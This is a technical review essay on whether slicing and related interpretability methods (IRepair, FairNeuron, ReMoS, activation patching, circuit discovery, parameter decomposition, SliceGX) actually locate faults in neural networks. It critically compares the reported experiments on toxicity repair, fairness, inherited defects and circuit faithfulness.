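With KL, repairing a fixed block worked on GPT-2 XL, slightly better than choosing the block again at every step. Imtiaz and colleagues plausibly suggest that repairing one block could fix more of the problem on that model because its top block was about 28% more sensitive than the next, compared with 8% on GPT-2 Large and 6.5% on GPT-Neo. But this is one success on one model, and the same approach without KL left toxicity at 37.4 on GPT-2 XL. The full method also used a learning rate 2.5 times as high with KL as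 without it. If the fixed versions used the same rates, the success may be due as much to the training as to which block was repaired.

The failures are also hard to interpret. On GPT-Neo, both alternatives left perplexity and toxicity close to their original values, so training may have changed the model too little. The paper gives tuned learning rates for the main methods but not for these alternatives, and a single block might need a higher rate.

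Repairing the least sensitive block is also a rather easy comparison to beat. By definition, small changes to that block have the least effect on the probability of toxic text, so training there would probably be slow wherever the toxicity came from. A better comparison would choose a *random* block at each step, which would spread the changes through the model as IRepair does, but without a diagnosis. If it worked about as well, the benefit would come from changing the model a little at a time. Imtiaz and colleagues don't report this experiment, so their results are good evidence for re-selection as a training method but much weaker evidence that the selected blocks contain the fault.

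They also claim that errors are concentrated in a small part of each model. The average sensitivity of the top 20% of blocks was higher than that of the rest by 121% on GPT-2 Large, 245% on GPT-2 XL and 1,138% on GPT-Neo. The abstract gives 773%, but the mean of these three is 501%, and they don't explain the difference. GPT-Neo had by far the greatest concentration, yet repairing its top block failed. The two results are compatible because several of its top blocks had similar scores, but this means a programmer can't rely on a high concentration by this measure to identify a single block to repair.

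### Using slices to choose training examples

A slice can also guide a repair by identifying training examples instead of weights. In *FAIRNEURON*, Gao, Zhai and colleagues (2022) did this for networks whose predictions depend unfairly on gender or race. They reason that accuracy and fairness sometimes require opposite changes to a neuron during training, and they look for the paths where this conflict occurs.

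FairNeuron starts from relative activations, as NNSlicer does. It then traces back from the output, and at each neuron it keeps the largest contributions until they add up to a set share of the neuron's value. This gives a path for every training example. A path counts as a conflict path if few examples follow it. In the paper's illustration, 40 examples follow four paths, with 25, 10, 3 and 2 examples on each. The cut-off is 0.3 times the largest count, or 7.5, so the last two paths are conflict paths and the five examples on them are "biased samples". (The printed algorithm puts the two groups the wrong way round, but the illustration is clear.)

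The network then trains again on all the examples, with dropout for the biased samples. Dropout switches off neurons at random so that the network can't rely too heavily on a few of them.

The tracing does not take gender, race or fairness into account. These seem to enter only when the researchers tune the settings. Gao and colleagues assume that rare paths are biased, reasoning that a network that used the wrong features for most people would be inaccurate. But a path could just as easily be rare because the person has an unusual job.

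FairNeuron was tested on three small networks. The gap in the table is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Data | Groups | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Gender | 83.9% | 83.2% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
| German credit | Gender | 73.4% | 74.4% | 4.8 points | 4.7 points |
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | Race | 62.1% | 79.9% | 34.1 points | 1.3 points |

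The method barely changed the gap on the credit data, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the dataset having only 600 records. On COMPAS, accuracy rose so much that the original network was probably badly trained, and better training may also account for some of the improvement in fairness.

But Gao and colleagues did make the random comparison missing from the IRepair experiments. They applied dropout to the same number of randomly chosen examples, apparently on COMPAS, and the gap was still 32.5 points, so the paths did pick out useful examples. This doesn't confirm that the conflict paths contain the fault, because the procedure turns on the network's ordinary dropout layers for those examples and doesn't specifically target the neurons on the paths.

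### Keeping defects out of a new model

IRepair slices a model to decide what to change, while *ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a slice to decide what to keep. ReMoS has the same first author as NNSlicer.

When a developer fine-tunes a public network (the teacher) for a new task, the resulting network (the student) can inherit the teacher's defects. An attacker can study the teacher to make adversarial inputs that also fool the student, or publish a teacher with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. Across seven attacks of these kinds, the students inherited between 53% and 98% of the defects.

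ReMoS runs the student's data through the teacher and records how often each part of the network is active. It combines this with the size of each weight to estimate which weights matter for the new task, resets the others, and then fine-tunes the network. The developer doesn't have to know what the defect is. The idea comes from ordinary software, where leaving out library code that an application doesn't use also leaves out the bugs in that code. ReMoS reduced inherited defects by 63% to 86% on image tasks and by 40% to 61% on language tasks, and lowered accuracy by about 3%.

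Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, proposed a tool called SeaM that searches for the weights to keep instead of inferring them from activity. It minimises

$$\mathcal{O} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{wr}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the loss on the new task and $\mathcal{L}_{wr}$ is the share of weights kept. The search gives each weight a score, keeps those with positive scores, and adjusts the scores over many rounds while it trains a new output layer.

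Qi and colleagues compared the tools by making adversarial images with the teacher and measuring how often the student misclassified them. Each figure is an average over five image collections.

| Method | ResNet18 | ResNet18 with added dropout layers | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79% | 44% | 66% |
| ReMoS | 40% | 20% | 19% |
| SeaM | 19% | 12% | 14% |

Without the added dropout layers, SeaM's students were about one percentage point less accurate on normal images than students from ordinary fine-tuning. ReMoS's students were three to six points less accurate.

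SeaM may have done better than ReMoS because it removed more weights, not because it was better at telling which ones carried the defects. It removed about half of the weights, while ReMoS removed 10% on ResNet18 and 3% on ResNet50, and Qi and colleagues give this as the reason for the difference in results. Any change that makes the student less like the teacher should make the teacher's adversarial images less effective, and a student trained from scratch would inherit none of the teacher's defects. Dropout doesn't locate defects, but adding dropout layers reduced the rate for ordinary fine-tuning on ResNet18 from 79% to 44%, almost as low as the rate for ReMoS without dropout.

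The result for ReMoS on ResNet50 is more impressive. Resetting only 3% of the weights reduced the rate from 66% to 19%, which would be surprising if the choice of weights didn't matter. Resetting the same number of random weights would show whether it does, but Qi and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Their other experiments show how much a search can achieve just by deleting weights. They used SeaM to cut image classifiers down to narrower tasks, such as recognising a single category. The smaller networks kept about 10% of the weights, all at their original values, and were nearly six percentage points more accurate on those tasks than the full networks. The new output layer probably explains part of the gain. But choosing which of several million weights to delete is a kind of training, so a good result doesn't mean the deleted weights were harmful.

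### Does a successful repair confirm the location?

Even a repair that beats every comparison may have changed something other than the source of the fault. In the earlier example of a network that doubled its answer, halving either of two weights corrected the output. A language model has many more places where a repair could work. For instance, a repair could make a late block suppress toxic words while earlier blocks still promote them.

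Research on stored facts suggests that this is a practical problem. To find where a language model stores a fact, researchers can use causal tracing, in which they disrupt the model's processing of a sentence, restore the original activations in one place at a time, and see where this brings back the right answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that causal tracing gave no indication of which layer would be best to edit to replace a fact, although a method that finds the fact should also show where to edit. Edits also worked in layers other than those where causal tracing had located the fact.

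The study also covered other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. For one of these, the tracing results were related to how well the edits worked, but the choice of layer to edit was a far better predictor.

One possible explanation is that causal tracing finds the wrong place. Another is that it finds the right place, but edits elsewhere in the model can also change the fact. If the second is correct, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. By the same reasoning, a block in IRepair could be the best one to train without being the source of the toxicity.

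More recent repair methods try to locate faults more precisely. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) connects failure attribution to repair in models that write code. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for an "error circuit", a small set of units whose suppression corrects wrong answers without spoiling right ones. Each unit is one row of a weight matrix in the layers between attention steps, far smaller than IRepair's blocks.

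The search for the circuit does not change the model's weights. Liu and colleagues collect questions that the model gets wrong and have another language model correct its answers with as few changes as possible. They then train an on-off switch for each unit, so that switching some units off makes the corrected answers more likely and leaves the model's good answers intact. Next, the partly switched-off model writes several answers to each question, and reinforcement learning adjusts the switches to favour the better ones. Finally, the method switches units back on wherever this does no harm. The researchers check the effect of suppressing the units that are still off, then switch those units on again and train their weights.

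This is a better test than repair alone because it checks, before any of the model's weights change, that the selected units affect the errors. On a set of math problems that the model had mostly got wrong, training a circuit of 1.4% of the units raised accuracy from 6% to 75.5%. On medical questions, training a circuit of about the same size raised accuracy from 0% to 81%. Across eight unrelated tests, the repaired models kept 99.4% of their original performance on average.

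The search still has a lot of freedom, because the models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each have roughly a million such units, and 1.4% of that is about 14,000. With that many switches, training might find a combination that compensates for an error instead of removing its cause, much as SeaM's search could improve a network by deleting parts of it.

Locating the error precisely also improved the repair only slightly. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, training the circuit raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, three percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, which does not locate the error.

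## Does a slice explain a decision?

A repair can correct a wrong answer without anyone learning why the network gave it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that NNSlicer can help explain why, since they regard a slice as an abstraction of the network's decision process.

Besides the detector of adversarial inputs, their evidence is a set of pictures. Each picture shows the neurons of one convolutional layer as pixels, blue for a positive count and red for a negative one. A normal photograph and its adversarial version look the same to a person, but their slices look different. The pictures don't show what the coloured neurons respond to, so a reader can't tell from them what the difference means.

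### What a list of neurons leaves out

A slice of an ordinary program is readable because its statements already mean something to a programmer. If the slice for a wrong total contains `sum = a + b`, the programmer knows what that line was supposed to do. Zhang and colleagues point out that a neuron has no such meaning. Someone who learns that neurons 14, 203 and 377 contributed to the answer "cat" still has to find out what those neurons represent.

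*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as a model that is expressed in terms people can understand and whose output stays close to the circuit's. Under the formal part of this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, which the paper acknowledges is not very useful. A slice without labels explains a decision only in this trivial sense.

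An explanation should also let us predict what would have happened if something had been different. If a network answered "cat" because of the ears, hiding the ears should make that answer less likely. A contribution count doesn't let us make such predictions. We can't work out from a neuron's count of +3 how far the "cat" score would fall if the neuron's activation changed.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, usually answer this second question by changing a part of the network and measuring the result.

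### Activation patching

Their basic tool is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it produced for another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the network. For example, a language model should continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

1. In the clean run, give the model this sentence and save its activations.
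2. In the corrupt run, give it an altered sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the apple.
3. In the patch run, repeat one of these runs but overwrite one component's activation with the one from the other run. The rest of the model computes as usual.

Researchers often measure the result by the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupt run. If copying the corrupt activation of one attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer) into the clean run lowers the difference to 1, the head accounts for 3 of the 7 points between the two runs. This tests whether the head is necessary for the answer. Copying its clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

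What the experiment explains depends on how the sentence is altered. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that if a name is replaced with a random one, the experiment tests how the network chooses the right name over a random name. NNSlicer always compares an input with the average of the training data, so it can identify what was unusual about a photograph, but it offers no direct way to find out why the network answered "cat" instead of "dog".

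### The average as a baseline

Interpretability researchers also use averages in mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over many inputs. For one synapse that leads into a weighted sum, this changes the sum by $-w_i\,\Delta x_i$, the quantity NNSlicer uses with its sign reversed. But mean ablation then passes the change through the rest of the network and measures the effect on the output, while NNSlicer keeps only a sign and continues tracing.

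A neuron's average activation may be a value that no real input produces. For example, a neuron that outputs either 0 or 10 might average 5. This is one reason Mueller and colleagues favour activations from a specific other input.

Still, an average is often a better baseline than zero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing, so the 27% drop is not good evidence that these neurons hold the answer. Their typical activation was 2.53, and it typically differed from the average over other questions by only 0.12.

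The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any question of this kind. NNSlicer would probably leave them out if it averaged over similar questions, which is the right result for explaining why the answer was Paris. If it averaged over all kinds of text, the same neurons might look important.

### From patching to circuits

Patching tests one component at a time. Circuit discovery combines many such tests to find a subnetwork that carries out a behaviour. ACDC (2023), an early automated method, starts with a graph of the whole model, in which the nodes are attention heads and the layers between attention steps. It tests each edge by replacing its signal with the one from a corrupt run. If the output changes very little, ACDC removes the edge. It repeats this until only edges with a larger effect remain.

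Both NNSlicer and ACDC need a threshold, and ACDC's results are sensitive to the choice. ACDC differs in that it measures the effect on the model's output before it removes anything.

Measuring every edge takes about as many runs as there are edges, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) therefore estimates the effects with a gradient:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{corrupt}} - a_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

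Here $a$ is the activation and $m$ is the measure of the output, such as the difference between two names' scores. A few runs are enough to estimate the effects of all the edges. The estimate can be poor because a gradient describes only small changes, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps.

If we replace the corrupt activation with an average, the difference in this formula is NNSlicer's relative activation with the opposite sign. The gradient carries the size of the effect through all the later layers, which NNSlicer's counts don't do. In the small network where the signs cancelled, this calculation gives the correct effect for both inputs.

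Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are closer to dynamic slices because each graph traces the model's answer to one prompt. Researchers build them using transcoders, simpler networks trained to imitate a model's layers using "features", only a few of which are active at once. The graph links the active features to one another and to the answer through weighted connections. Researchers remove the weak connections, label the remaining features from the text that activates them, and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for locating and changing behaviour in language models, classes these graphs as a form of circuit discovery.

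Attribution graphs thus provide both labels and predictions. But they describe the transcoders, which only approximate the model, so a path in the graph may not exist in the model.

Yavuz describes a test of one such graph by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Researchers used the graph to find 18 neurons. Removing these changed the answer to "Simba" and lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead left that probability at 0.91.

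### How well the methods find circuits

Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark, MIB, to compare circuit methods on the same tasks. They measure faithfulness by how much of the full model's preference for the right answer a circuit recovers:

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\mathcal{N})$ is the result for the full model, $m(\mathcal{C})$ for the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ for a model with every component ablated. If these are 4, 3 and −3, the circuit recovers 6/7 of the preference, or 0.86.

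The value of $f$ depends on the size of the circuit, so the benchmark tests circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. One of its two main scores is the average distance between $f$ and 1 across these sizes, where 0 is best. The last column of the table instead uses a model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit. It gives the AUC for distinguishing the edges in that circuit from the others, where 1 is best.

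| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama | Easy science questions, Llama | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | too slow | too slow | too slow | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

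MIB doesn't include NNSlicer. The most similar method in the benchmark is probably information flow routes, which scores edges from an ordinary run without intervening. It keeps an edge if one component's output is very similar to the next component's input. Its circuits were usually better than random ones, but they were worse than random in 3 of 11 combinations of model and task, and the gradient methods nearly always beat them by a wide margin.

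This is a warning for slicing, but the test favours the gradient methods. MIB evaluates a circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from altered inputs, and EAP and EAP-IG approximate the same operation when they choose edges. MIB also tested whether methods ranked the right edges highly in a model with a known circuit. Information flow routes did as well as EAP-IG there, and exact patching did worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave exact patching too few examples because it was so slow, and that measuring edges separately may not predict the effect of changing many together. One model isn't much evidence either way, but it shows that a method's faithfulness score doesn't always match how well it finds the right parts.

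*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark. One team noticed that an edge could help the right answer in some samples of the data and hurt it in others. They recalculated the edge scores on many resampled datasets and dropped the edges whose scores kept changing sign. Together with two other changes to how they selected edges, this slightly improved the benchmark score for names on GPT-2 Small, from 0.03 to 0.02 (lower is better). But on one set of multiple-choice questions they scored 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

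NNSlicer can likewise drop inconsistent synapses from its slices when it adds up counts over many inputs. This has drawbacks for debugging, but it may help the slice behave like the full network.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

A faithfulness score also depends on the details of the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small changes in the method could alter the scores considerably, and that there often isn't one correct choice. In the sentence about Mary and John, zero ablation requires the circuit to include the parts of the network that determine that the next word should be a name. With mean ablation, the activations outside the circuit can supply that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name is right.

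Bayat Makou and colleagues found an even larger effect from the choice of which connections to keep during the test. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. NNSlicer's pruning experiment deleted individual synapses, so it was closer to a test that keeps only the selected connections.

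Repeated searches with the same procedure can find different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG's circuits change significantly when researchers draw a new sample from the same data, and proposes a more stable variant. A common measure of stability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also uses, divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 score 0.33.

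Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences matter. They had five language models copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were. ACDC produced 75 circuits, with different edges for common and rare tokens. But circuits found with one kind of token also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers' tests did detect the difference when they trained models to use two different rules. So the search seems to have picked one of many equivalent circuits.

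*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis, all defensible, and found, less reassuringly, that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This and the previous result can both be right, since changing the inputs under one procedure affects the analysis less than changing the procedure. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) experimented on small networks and found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit.

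Yavuz checked this exhaustively for individual neurons, using two-step questions in which the model has to identify Simba, for example, before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question, whose answer is Simba, into the harder one. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

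Yavuz then tried all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. Some of the effect was just disruption, because activations from an unrelated question also removed much of the model's preference for the right answer.

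Neurons outside a slice may therefore still be relevant, and some neurons inside it may not be needed. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. NNSlicer would give the same slice each time for the same input and averages, so its users would have to vary θ or calculate the averages from different samples of the training data.

### Neurons with several meanings

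Labelling the neurons in a slice is hard because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this in artificial and biological networks, and adds that attention heads are no easier to interpret.

Suppose a neuron's average output is 1, but it outputs 6 for cats' faces and for the fronts of cars. If a photograph shows a cat sitting on a car, its relative activation is +5, and the neuron may get a positive count for "cat". We can't tell from the slice whether the network recognised the cat or has learned to associate cats with cars. Removing the neuron doesn't settle this either, since it takes away both signals.

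The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a pattern across many neurons. To try to recover the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) cites earlier work that split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and later work that extracted about 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model.

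A slice made of such features might be much shorter and easier to read. But someone has to train the second network and label an enormous number of features, and the explanation leaves out whatever the second network fails to rebuild.

The features also don't always locate concepts better than neurons do. In another part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues predicted how a model's answer should change if they overwrote a concept, such as the correct option in a science question. They tested the prediction by overwriting either selected ordinary dimensions of the model's activations or selected features from an autoencoder. With Gemma 2 2B, the prediction was correct 82% of the time for ordinary dimensions and 70% for features, averaged over layers. For the carried digit in addition, the figures were 33% and 32%. Neurons can therefore be good places to intervene even when they are hard to label.

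### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for meaningful parts in a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix of weights as a sum of simple matrices, each of which detects one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output. A small example, which isn't theirs, shows what this can add to slicing:

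$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first part responds to the sum of two inputs and the second to their difference. If both inputs are 1, the second part outputs zero. A slice of synapses has to keep all four because they all contribute to the result, but a slice of these parts needs only the first.

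The VPD method trains these parts together with a network that predicts how important each part is for a given input. Parts with zero importance should be removable in *any* combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. During training, VPD searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

This is stricter than deleting everything outside the slice at once. In the earlier network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, Hadad and colleagues would want a search to discard the first two terms, which cancel, but Braun and colleagues would count both as important because removing either one alone changes the output. Braun and colleagues' standard is better for explaining how this network works, while Hadad and colleagues' is better for finding the smallest network that produces the same output.

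In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, VPD found about 10,000 parts in use. On average, 205 of them (2.1%) mattered at any one position in a text. Some of the parts are easy to describe. In one attention layer, for example, one part responds to forms of the verb "to be" and another to line breaks.

The parts don't yet account for everything the model does. Switching on only the parts above a cut-off for importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after only 8% to 12% of its training. Removing supposedly unimportant parts also caused severe damage when the search for a harmful combination ran for 160 steps or more. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable, but the results leave some doubt about which parts are unimportant.

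These experiments are nevertheless the most promising answer so far to the problem of units. Their main drawback is that the decomposed model is small. Llama 3.1 8B has over 100 times as many parameters.

### Explaining a graph network layer by layer

*SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses slicing to explain graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them. A network that detects fraudulent reviews, for instance, treats each review as a node and links reviews by the same person or of the same product. Each layer updates a node's representation using its neighbours, so after three layers the answer can depend on reviews three links away.

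SliceGX cuts the network after a chosen layer and connects that layer directly to the final predictor. The output of this shortened network, called the "model slice", indicates what the network would have predicted at that stage. The explanation is a connected part of the input graph, not a set of neurons. This avoids the problem of labels, because a user can look up the review that each node represents.

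To find an explanation, SliceGX scores sets of nodes by

$$f = \gamma I + (1-\gamma) D$$

where $I$ measures how many nodes the set influences, $D$ measures how varied the nodes around it are, and $\gamma$ balances the two. It builds a set by repeatedly adding the pair of nodes that raises the score most, along with the nodes needed to connect them. It then checks whether this part of the graph gives the same answer by itself, or whether removing its links changes the answer. Either is enough. If the check fails, it swaps nodes until a set passes, and if none does, it returns the whole neighbourhood.

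Yu and colleagues compared SliceGX with six other methods on 100 nodes from each of six graphs. The table gives the average fall in the probability that the network assigns to its answer. This probability should fall a lot when a good explanation is removed from the graph, and only a little when everything except the explanation is removed.

| Graph | Explanation removed: SliceGX | Explanation removed: best other method | Only explanation kept: SliceGX | Only explanation kept: best other method |
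|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-shapes (artificial) | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Tree-Cycles (artificial) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Cora | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Coauthor CS | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| YelpChi | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Amazon | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

SliceGX was best throughout, and Yu and colleagues report that it was 6 to 55 times as fast as its competitors. Its lead is partly due to its built-in check, which tests for nearly the same thing as these measures. The explanations could also be long, with a limit of 5% of the graph's nodes, which would be 500 in a graph of 10,000 reviews.

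In a debugging example from Yu and colleagues, a three-layer network wrongly labels a fraudulent review as benign. Versions of the network shortened to one or two layers label it correctly, so the error appears at the third layer. Comparing the explanations for the second and third layers points to a benign review three links away. They suggest retraining the third layer or using only two layers.

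A programmer could use this kind of account because it names a stage, a likely cause and a change to try, but the paper doesn't report a test of that change. The final predictor also learned from the third layer's output, so its answers after one or two layers may be unreliable. The paper's definition requires an earlier layer's answer to match the final one, which it doesn't here. The explanations for the first two layers can show why the network was right at those stages, but not directly why it went wrong afterwards.

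### Slices as a first filter

A slice can help someone find an explanation, even if it isn't one itself, by narrowing down the parts worth testing by intervention. Interpretability researchers already combine fast and slow methods in this way. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, they often use gradients to rank components before patching them. In the two-step questions, Yavuz ranked the neurons with a gradient, measured the top 300 one by one, and then chose 12 to test in combination. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, one team used EAP-IG's scores to start a slower, more precise search.

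NNSlicer could save a lot of time in this role. Testing each of ResNet18's 11 million parameters separately would take about three hours per image, even at a millisecond per run, while computing a slice takes about nine minutes. Patching could then start with the synapses that have the largest counts.

A filter can safely include parts that turn out not to matter, because the next step will reject them, but any parts it leaves out are lost. It would therefore make sense to set θ low and to record positive and negative updates separately, so that a neuron with 50 of each isn't treated the same as one with none.

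NNSlicer would still have to compete with gradients, which are much faster, estimate the size of each effect, and already work on language models. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods. A researcher could easily do so on a small image classifier by measuring the true effect of every neuron with mean ablation, then checking which method ranked the most important neurons higher.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested whether their slices help people, and the user in the fraudulent review example is imaginary. Braun and colleagues tested whether their parts respond to coherent kinds of text, but a language model judged this. In the DEFault++ study, 21 people chose repairs more accurately with the tool's diagnoses, but those diagnoses named a faulty component and a probable cause, which is much easier to act on than a list of neurons.

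A similar experiment could test slices directly. Some participants would get a slice for a network's wrong answer, and others would get a random set of neurons of the same size. Both groups would also see example images that activate each neuron. They would predict which changes to the input image would correct the answer. If the slice explains the decision, the participants who have it should predict better.
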